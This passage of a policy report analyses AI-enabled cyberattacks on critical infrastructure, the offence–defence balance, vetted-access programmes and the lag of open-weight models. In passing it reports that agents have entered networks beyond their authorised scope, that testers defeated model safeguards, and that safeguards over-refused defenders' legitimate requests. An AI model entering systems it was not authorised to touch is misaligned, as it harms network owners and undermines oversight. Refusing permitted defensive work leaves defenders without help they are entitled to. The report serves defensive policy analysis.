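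In November 2026 the NCSC also published a newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028. A press release that month, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), carried the headline that Britain was "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The agency's annual report made the more specific judgement that ransomware involving AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to hit the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

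One such attack would make the forecast correct, even if it affected only an organisation's office computers. If 30 ransomware attacks hit critical infrastructure over two years, and each had a 5% chance of using AI-powered malware, there would be a 79% chance that at least one used it. A high probability of this kind therefore doesn't imply a high probability of a national blackout.

The same annual review includes *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in which the NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work at a larger scale, but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, blamed the expected rise in incidents on old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit in large numbers, rather than on new kinds of attack.

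After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. The NCSC was especially concerned about networks that don't meet its recommended security standards. It added that the attacks would probably be detectable and that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

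"Possible – perhaps likely" isn't one of the standard phrases, so it has no fixed probability range. "A proportion" is also vague, since it could mean 1% of networks or half of them. The statement is a useful warning, but it is too imprecise to use directly in a risk model. The NCSC said more clearly that any organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It also expected openly available models to reach similar capabilities during 2027, which could increase the number of capable attackers.

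### Capability, intent and damage

Some of the apparent disagreement about what AI can do arises because the estimates describe models from different dates. Murray and colleagues' lower level describes the AI of October 2025, while the NCSC's December warning followed tests of models released between July and November 2026. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury go further in a joint statement, judging that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cybersecurity.

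GovAI's caution is compatible with these warnings because it concerns a much harder task. An AI could be better than a skilled practitioner at breaking into one company and still be unable to coordinate attacks on hundreds of power sites. A case against GovAI's view would need evidence that AI can handle that coordination, and more successes against single networks would provide only part of it.

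A more important disagreement concerns intent. GovAI emphasises that states fear retaliation, while Horne said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI in operations against British infrastructure. China has repeatedly denied such accusations. Even if Horne is right, a state may want to enter infrastructure networks to spy or prepare for war, not to cause a blackout in peacetime. Volt Typhoon's long, quiet presence in American networks is consistent with those aims.

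*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that terrorists could be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they are less accountable and less afraid of retaliation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that AI might help attackers hide their identity, which could make states less afraid of retaliation too. If so, AI could increase the number of willing attackers even if their goals stay the same.

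How much AI increases the risk therefore depends on whether attackers lack the intent to attack or the ability to succeed. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a state will try to black out a large region, and an attempt would already have an 80% chance of success. If AI raises that chance to 90%, the yearly risk increases only from 1.6% to 1.8%. Suppose instead that a terrorist group is certain to try but has a 0.01% chance of success. If AI raises that chance to 1%, the yearly risk from the group increases a hundredfold. GovAI replies that an AI capable of helping unskilled attackers that much would probably be even more dangerous in other ways.

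Estimates of damage differ partly because they measure different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, used $20 billion a year as a threshold for catastrophic economic damage. One anonymous participant argued that cyberattacks involving AI already exceed it. GovAI's thresholds apply to the damage from a single attack, so thousands of ordinary crimes could together exceed the study's yearly threshold without any of them coming close to causing a major blackout.

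The damage from attacks that involve AI also differs from the damage that AI adds. If such attacks cost $150 billion a year and would have cost $125 billion without AI, their total would far exceed $20 billion, but AI would have added only $25 billion. Nobody can measure the added damage directly, because it depends on what the same attackers would have done without AI.

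## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

AI can find software flaws for attackers or for the developers who will fix them, so a more capable model doesn't automatically favour either side. Much depends on how many of the flaws defenders find and how quickly system owners install the fixes.

### A fixed set of openings

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that growing investment on both sides tends to help attackers at first and defenders later. They compare defence to building a wall along a border. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half the border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective.

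They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them and defenders find D. If the searches are independent, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know about is

A × (N − D) ÷ N

The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected flaws that only the attackers know |
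|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

If attackers and defenders each find one flaw, there is a 90% chance that they have found different ones. As both sides search harder, the number of flaws that attackers have found and defenders have missed rises at first, then starts to fall once defenders have found half of all the flaws.

The same improvement in AI can therefore have opposite effects. Suppose AI lets both sides find five times as many flaws. The expected number that attackers find and defenders miss rises from 0.9 to 2.5 if each side used to find one of the ten, but falls from 1.6 to zero if each used to find two.

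Garfinkel and Dafoe also considered the case where attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders. If both sides always find the same five flaws, attackers have no zero-days. AI tools may overlap more than human experts do in the flaws they find, and several teams using AI found the same PHP flaws in 2026. Because of this possibility, Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

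Their formula leaves out the delay before owners install a patch. Suppose defenders find eight of the ten flaws and publish patches, but a slow owner has installed only three. Attackers can study the other five patches to learn how to get in. If they could have found only two flaws on their own, they now have about 5.4 to use against this owner instead of two. The defenders' search has made this owner less safe, although it protected everyone who patched quickly.

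### Why attackers could gain more

In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, Withers (2025) writes that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers. It lets defenders watch large networks continuously and respond at the speed of an automated attack. But he argues this could change, partly because the best AI is becoming expensive to run.

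Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine. If a thorough AI search costs $500 per system, a company with 1,000 systems must pay $500,000 to check them all, while an attacker can pick ten and pay $5,000. Withers acknowledges that the price of a given level of capability has fallen at least tenfold a year. However, the newest models remain expensive, and they often do better when they run longer.

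Results from 2026 make this argument look less important, at least for now. The AI agents that took over AISI's Zero Energy network typically cost a few hundred dollars or less per run, which most companies could afford. Defenders can also share the cost of searching common software. A $20,000 search of a program that 10,000 companies use costs $2 per company. The argument is stronger for software that only one organisation uses, because that organisation must pay for the whole search.

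Withers is also worried about AI that can automate a whole attack. Sophisticated attacks have usually taken months to prepare, and governments can't easily predict which targets they will need in a war. He thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI reduced the preparation to days, a government could choose its targets after the fighting began, and defenders would have less time to notice it preparing. Agents that could work inside a network without contacting their operators would be even harder to detect, because defenders often discover intruders by spotting such contact.

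The attacks of 2026 partly support him, since agents did most of the technical work in some of them. But people still chose the targets, and no known case combined this degree of automation with physical disruption.

Unreliable AI may also harm defenders more than attackers. If a tool gets 10 of 1,000 changes wrong, an attacker has ten failed attempts, but a utility may have ten broken machines. Attackers who don't care about collateral damage can therefore use a new model long before a careful operator would trust it.

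The two works disagree most deeply about the number of flaws. Withers thinks complex software has too many for finding them all to be practical. If a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 500, attackers still have 475 that defenders missed. If each side finds 1,000, attackers have 900. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives the same result, but their hopeful long-run outcome requires defenders to find most of the flaws, and to do so faster than programmers add new ones. Large programs may be a long way from that point.

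### AISI's search of its own cloud systems

Defenders have an advantage because they can give an AI model their source code and access to their own network. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of the institute's research platform. Staff searched a separate copy with no real data and assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

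In one of the three methods they tried, an AI agent only read the source code. This produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws turned out to be minor, impossible to exploit or already handled elsewhere in the code. The method was the easiest to start but took the most staff time, because only experienced engineers could sort the reports.

The other two methods let AI test the running system, either by itself or with a security researcher approving each action. Both found a five-step route that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth of tokens, which is less than one engineer's pay for the two weeks.

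AISI fixed the problems it found, including one that let an intruder impersonate other users. It thinks almost any recent model would give defenders useful results. The British government's Cyber Coordination Centre has published a similar case study, done with AISI.

The search also tested AISI's systems for detecting attacks. A basic commercial system detected none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take over accounts. An organisation with only the basic system might have missed a real attacker using the same models.

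AISI is an unusually well-prepared defender. It has security experts, engineers who wrote the code and a copy of the system they can safely attack. A typical hospital or waterworks has none of these for its medical or industrial equipment.

### Proving that software is safe

Defenders could avoid the race to find individual flaws if they could prove that a whole type of flaw is absent. Formal verification is a way to do this. Somebody states precisely what a program must or must not do, and a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof that the program meets that requirement. The proof covers every input within its scope, not just the inputs somebody tested.

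Formal verification used to take so much expert labour that few projects attempted it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make the method far cheaper. False steps invented by a model matter little, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude sometimes had to patch bugs first, because nobody can prove that a faulty program is correct.

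The proofs cover less than readers might assume from the number of libraries. For one library, used with RISC-V chips, they show that certain single-task test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This result doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several tasks at once, and it doesn't rule out other mistakes, such as giving a user access to somebody else's records.

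A correct proof can also leave a system vulnerable if the statement it proves omits an important danger, and the proof checker cannot detect the omission. A proof about a software library does not stop an attacker who has a stolen password, and it would not have protected the American water utilities whose controllers were open to the internet.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests first verifying widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, because the work is less likely to fail and would benefit many people. It recommends other protections for larger programs. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* is more optimistic, arguing that AI could let developers prove that flaws are absent instead of racing to patch them. Galois specialises in formal methods, so it would benefit if more developers adopted them.

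Even so, formal verification is probably the best answer to Withers's point about inexhaustible flaws. A proof that a program has no memory errors rules out all of them, however many there would otherwise have been. Withers makes an exception for a fundamental change in how people develop software, and proofs could be such a change if they became easy to produce.

### Why infrastructure may gain least

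These advances mostly help people who write software, but utilities mostly buy theirs. The owner of an old controller usually has no source code to give an AI model and may have no way to get a fix if the manufacturer no longer supports the device.

Dragos points out that most AI tools for finding vulnerabilities have been built and tested on office systems. Nextgov/FCW reported in *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) that some industrial suppliers were annoyed that Anthropic left them out of the first group with access to Claude Mythos Preview. Dragos later joined the group.

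Testing a live plant is also risky, since the test may stop a pump. A simulation avoids this risk. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, and Anthropic reports that this took far less time than a human expert would have needed. But a small utility could hardly build such a simulation itself.

Most US water systems are small, which makes them harder to defend. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and more than 90% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Cyber Readiness Institute uses a broader count of 156,000 public systems, of which more than 97% serve fewer than 10,000 customers. Many have old equipment and hardly any IT staff.

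If each of the 45,000 small community water systems needed one week of an expert's time, the work would take one person about 865 years. AI could reduce the time spent on each system, but someone would still have to talk to the operators and check that the water keeps flowing after a change. Information about threats can also cost money. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* reports that some sharing groups now charge membership fees after funding cuts.

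### The August 2026 warning and aid for utilities

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations warned that defenders had only months to prepare for much more widespread AI attacks. Their open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, named hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. It asked every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses urgently, and to add other protections where a patch would interrupt an essential service. It also asked governments to pay for defence where operators can't afford it, and AI companies to provide money, training and practical help.

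Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. The security blog flyingpenguin objected that most of the signatories were vendors. They could profit if frightened customers spent more on security. But the warning held up fairly well, since attackers were using AI agents widely by that autumn.

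Several aid programmes began around the same time.

| Programme | Start in 2026 | What it offers | Published reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water Watch Center | Early August | Free monitoring and advice for small water utilities | Utilities in 26 states by November |
| Project Watershed 250 | 31 August | Free security services from 13 companies for six months | Texas only |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | 3 September | $1 billion of subsidised AI access and support | Size of the first training group undisclosed |
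| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | 8 October | AI models and engineers for companies that protect utilities | 11 founding partners |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | 20 October | $10 million of security tools, installation and training | Up to 500 utilities |

The letter didn't cause all of this activity. The Water Watch Center opened before it, and the White House had been developing the Texas project for months, according to *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026). The July attacks on water utilities probably gave the programmes more urgency than the letter did.

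OpenAI's billion dollars is by far the largest sum, but it is credit for the company's own products, according to *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026). Providing the credit may cost OpenAI much less than a billion. Water and electricity companies also share it with local governments, small banks, charities and open-source projects. OpenAI wants recipients to use the credit within six months. If a plant can install fixes only during a yearly shutdown, the shutdown has about a 50% chance of falling outside that period.

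After the July attacks, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that teams found problems, developed patches and confirmed that the patches worked while the water systems kept running. This suggests that repairs don't always interrupt service, but OpenAI doesn't say how many utilities it helped.

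StateScoop reported that an earlier Anthropic programme offered state, local and tribal governments up to $15 million in credits. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, so the total would cover 150 maximum awards. Anthropic's October programme instead works through security companies that utilities already use. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it was unclear who would pay for the computing or how the companies would test fixes without disrupting service.

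The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation offers small utilities more of the help they lack: Accenture, a consulting firm, installs and configures monitoring tools made by Dragos, and the SANS Institute trains the staff. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that 97% of American water, electricity and gas utilities are small enough to qualify. The $10 million comes to $20,000 for each of the first 500 utilities. Even if all 500 were small water systems, they would make up about 1% of the country's small water systems.

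*Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) describes the Water Watch Center as a joint project of the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers. The center may grow more easily because its security companies can watch many utilities from one place. The count of states shows how widely the help has spread but not how many utilities receive it, which could be anywhere from 26 to several thousand.

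### A software company, a hospital and a small water utility

AI probably already favours large software companies that use it well. They have their own source code, staff who can judge the flaws AI reports, and a way to send updates to all their customers. By June 2026, organisations working with Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high-severity flaws in their code, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). Even if AI exaggerated the severity of many, attackers can no longer rely on those the organisations have fixed. Customers who install updates slowly may fare worse.

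AI can help a hospital's security staff notice an intruder in the office network before ransomware spreads, which matters because attackers now move so fast that people alone may respond too late. But the hospital can't repair the software inside a scanner, and automatic defences are dangerous near patients because wrongly disconnecting a monitor could hide an emergency, whereas the same mistake with an office laptop only interrupts someone's work. The American hospital group Providence uses AI for frequent, low-risk security tasks but remains cautious about systems that directly affect care, according to a summary published alongside Leiserson's *AI-Powered Cyber Threats Further Exposing Society's Fragile Foundations* (2026). For medical equipment, attackers may well gain more from AI than defenders over the next few years.

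AI currently favours attackers most clearly when the target is a small water utility without outside help. It can explain the utility's controllers to an attacker who has never seen one, but the utility has no code for AI to search and no one to interpret the results. Yet a water utility may also be easier to secure than a web browser, because it has far fewer ways in. The worst weaknesses may be a default password or a controller connected to the internet, which a visiting engineer could perhaps fix in a day without AI.

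### The transition and the long run

Defenders have good reason for hope in the long run, because they could use AI to find most of the flaws in important software before release and to prove that some types of flaw are absent. This would make attacks harder even for someone with an equally good AI model. However, attackers could still deceive employees or steal passwords, and AI-written code could add new flaws as fast as AI finds old ones.

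The transition is more dangerous because fixes reach many machines late, and it will last longest for owners of old equipment. If utilities replace a fifteenth of their controllers each year, two-thirds of today's controllers will still be running in five years, however secure the new ones are.

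## Restricting access to capable models

Delaying attackers' access to the best AI models would give defenders more time to install fixes. Developers and governments have tried several ways to do this, all of which require the developer to keep control of the model.

### What restrictions are meant to achieve

A developer can give a new model to selected defenders first, so they can fix flaws while attackers still have weaker tools. It can also check who its users are and let only approved people use the model for sensitive security work. These checks are useful because a defender's request to test an exploit can look the same as a criminal's.

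Safeguards in public models let people without special access use the same technology for ordinary work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 can search source code for flaws, but its safeguards block writing exploits, simulating attacks and searching compiled programs without their source code, according to SecurityWeek. In some Anthropic products, an older model answers the blocked requests. The block on searching compiled programs makes the model less useful to owners of industrial controllers, who rarely have the source code.

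Safeguards also hinder legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models refused many defenders' requests. Expert testers have defeated safeguards, including those on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Governments can review a model before its release. Officials may know things about attackers that the developer doesn't, and they aren't selling the model. A review also gives agencies some warning, so they can protect their own systems.

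### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as "differential access", meaning some users get a capability before others. The 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, were mostly large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

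Members could use the model to search their own software and open-source projects for flaws, and to carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks made with the owner's permission. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 5,000 searches like the one it ran on OpenBSD. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It set no end date and had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public.

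On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program. Many of them work in power, water, health care and communications, and all had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also joined, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

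Project Glasswing's roughly 200 members can protect far more people than they employ, because other organisations rely on their software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the members could affect more than 100 million people. But it says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The project had reached at most a thousandth of them.

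Anthropic's lead over its rivals was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on AISI's advanced expert-level exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview remained far better at writing browser exploits.

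Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't show that Glasswing was unnecessary, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and attackers need time to learn how to use a new model. By autumn, attackers were using AI agents widely.

The head start also helped less than it could have, because developers fixed flaws much more slowly than AI found them. A longer head start would have helped mainly if more people had been available to write and install patches.

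### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI gave access to many more people than Glasswing did from the start. It launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Glasswing had about 50 members at the time.

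In May OpenAI offered three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, approved defenders could use a version that refused fewer requests, and a small group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised penetration testing. *GPT‑5.5とGPT‑5.5‑CyberでTrusted Access for Cyberを拡大* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to accept more security requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A specialised "cyber" model can therefore be dangerous because it refuses fewer requests, even if it is little more capable than the public version.

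OpenAI reorganised the programme in August, and Anthropic introduced a similar system on 6 October. The table draws on OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Permitted work | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most defensive work | Daybreak Blue, with general models | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations |
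| Testing exploits and simulating attacks | Daybreak Red, with specialised cyber models | Red Team Access, for organisations with up to 75 users |
| High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | No separate tier | Specialized Access, for organisations with up to 25 users |

Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access six months after the project began. Anthropic reviews every application for that tier with the US government and has no target time for these reviews. It aims to answer Defense Access applicants in two days and Red Team applicants in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Most infrastructure operators need only Defense Access. Anthropic prohibits users in every tier from causing physical damage.

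It is unclear how much Daybreak Blue still blocks. OpenAI says the safeguards are tailored to authorised defensive work, whereas Axios reports that users get GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails.

In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, initially for a small number of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) attributes this limit to concern that the model could greatly aid cyberattacks if malicious users had access to it. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This matters because vetting users doesn't prevent an agent from entering someone else's network on its own, as OpenAI's agents have done.

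Any check on users will make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, of whom 100 are criminals and the rest are defenders. If the checks stop 95% of the criminals but wrongly turn away 10% of the defenders, five criminals get in and 990 defenders are left out. Stricter checks would stop more criminals but also exclude more defenders. It therefore makes sense to check people lightly for ordinary defence and thoroughly for work that could do more harm.

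A criminal who fails the checks can still try to steal an approved account. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. Anthropic requires Red Team applicants to confirm that they carry out background checks and use phishing-resistant logins. It also keeps records of most customers' use so it can look for misuse after approval.

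A small water utility could probably pass Anthropic's basic checks, but it may have nobody who can use the model. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore let security firms build their models into products and services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes one such partner programme. In some of Anthropic's products, customers don't give the model instructions and receive only a result, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a criminal can't steer the model towards an attack.

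Giving customers a model's results instead of access to the model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A detailed report on a flaw in open-source code applies to every machine that runs the code. The reader would still have to write an exploit, but could use another model for that.

Anthropic said on 8 December that it would block everyone, including vetted customers, from using Claude to break encryption, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). This prevents people from misusing approved accounts for this purpose, but it also stops outside cryptographers from using Claude to test the algorithms that everyone relies on.

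### The American measures of June 2026

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it doesn't create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

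The two models used the same underlying technology, but Fable 5 had safeguards and was broadly available, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. The order therefore affected ordinary customers as well as security teams. Martin describes it as a ban on access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic described it as a directive to suspend all access. Both descriptions could be accurate if Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

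One argument for these measures is that a developer earns money by releasing a model but doesn't suffer most of the harm from an attack. A government can weigh that harm and assess the model against classified intelligence about foreign hackers. If officials become worried after a release, suspending access for a few weeks may do less harm than leaving a dangerous model available while they investigate.

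Secrecy makes the measures hard to judge. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Officials have good reason to hide the details of a test that contains working exploits, but much less reason to hide the standard a model must meet. Unless outsiders know that standard, they can't tell whether the government treats companies equally.

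The legal basis is also open to dispute. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. A customer who uses Claude over the internet gets its answers, but the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. Some answers are arguably sensitive technology themselves, but that is a weaker basis for withdrawing a whole model. Companies also have little choice about joining a voluntary framework if they expect an export order for declining.

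Defenders also lost tools. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that it had restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations". Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries, so some foreign defenders may have waited longer. The order did not stop attackers who used other models.

Testing a model before release avoids most of this disruption, because nobody depends on the model yet. The 30-day framework is therefore easier to justify than the June order, provided the government publishes its standards.

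### How far open-weight models trail

None of these restrictions work on a model whose parameters, or weights, are public. AISI estimates how long the restrictions can delay access to a capability by finding closed models that roughly match a new open-weight model and counting the months between the releases. Through most of 2025, open-weight models were 6–10 months behind. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4–7 months.

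The July estimate relied heavily on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks. On AISI's simulated networks, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the network comparison weaker because it had few simulated networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the capabilities of open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their results.

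Open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although it didn't get as far as the Opus models.

For a while it looked as if open-weight models might struggle to match the big improvement that came with Mythos Preview. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in tests, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, failed to take full control using any of 41 known flaws, whereas the most capable models did so with 20 on average.

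The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that safeguards may have contributed to the gap between Kimi K3 and the US models. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. If Claude refuses to write exploits, a rival model can't learn to write them from Claude's answers. Safeguards might therefore slow the spread of dangerous skills even to models that have no safeguards themselves.

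Any delay from restricting access was short. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on the institute's new simulated networks. Kimi completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These differences could easily be due to chance, so it is fair to call the models comparable. Neither model took over Zero Energy, a protected network that OpenAI's two Astra models had taken over. Nobody was defending any of the networks during the tests.

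Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, four months before Moonshot released Kimi and five months before it published Kimi's weights. The publication date matters more for security, because until then Moonshot could cut off a user.

Moonshot said it removed hacking data before publishing Kimi's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Yet Kimi refused none of AISI's tests, and each successful attack cost about $42. Removing the data may still have made the model less capable. But if hacking skill comes mostly from general ability in coding and reasoning, as Mythos Preview's seems to, a developer can't remove it without also making the model worse at coding and reasoning.

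The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models has stayed roughly the same since July, but the danger has grown because open-weight models can now do what only the best closed models could do in June. If the lag stays at 4–7 months, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in November, would appear between March and June 2027, in line with the NCSC's forecast.

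### A defender who needs a year

Suppose that a closed model reveals a new danger to a utility's controllers, and the utility needs 12 months to replace them. If attackers can't misuse the closed model, the utility is safe from this danger until an open-weight model catches up. After that it is exposed for

months exposed = delay before starting + 12 − lag

The table gives the result for both of AISI's ranges.

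| Lag of open-weight models | Exposure if work starts at once | Exposure if work starts three months later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 7 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 11 months |

At the July lag of 4–7 months, even a utility that starts immediately is exposed for 5–8 months. These figures are optimistic, because attackers have already misused closed models, as they did in Mexico, and because utilities rarely order new controllers as soon as an AI model is announced.

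To avoid any exposure, the utility would have to start replacing its controllers 5–8 months before the closed model appeared, when nobody could yet show what the model would do. Utilities therefore can't wait for proof of each new danger before they replace old equipment. But the lag between closed and open-weight models is long enough for quicker measures, such as taking controllers off the internet. If these take six weeks, the utility can finish them well before an open-weight model catches up, then replace the controllers while that protection is in place.

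Glasswing's first members had about seven months between the April announcement and the publication of Kimi's weights. Those that joined in June, including many infrastructure companies, had about five. That was long enough for a software company to distribute many patches, but not long enough for every plant to install them.

### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital or power company can run one on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send maps of its network to an outside company. It can adapt the model to its own equipment and pay only for computing. Researchers can study how the model works, which some safety research requires. No company or government can suddenly take the model away, which would matter to a defender who lost access to Mythos 5 in June.

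The permanence of open-weight releases also helps attackers. AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. Users can often remove the safeguards that remain. If Anthropic finds that it released a closed model too early, it can withdraw the model the same day, but Moonshot can't recall copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded.

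This difference justifies more caution before publishing a model's weights than before offering a closed model, but it doesn't justify a ban on every open-weight model. If attackers already have an equally capable one, releasing another adds little danger and may give defenders a better tool. The first open-weight model to reach a new level of hacking ability deserves the most scrutiny.

American restrictions can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a capable model, but any company could let outsiders test a model before publishing its weights. British and American government testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot planned to release the weights. The UK AI Security Institute published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 8 December, when anyone could already download the model.
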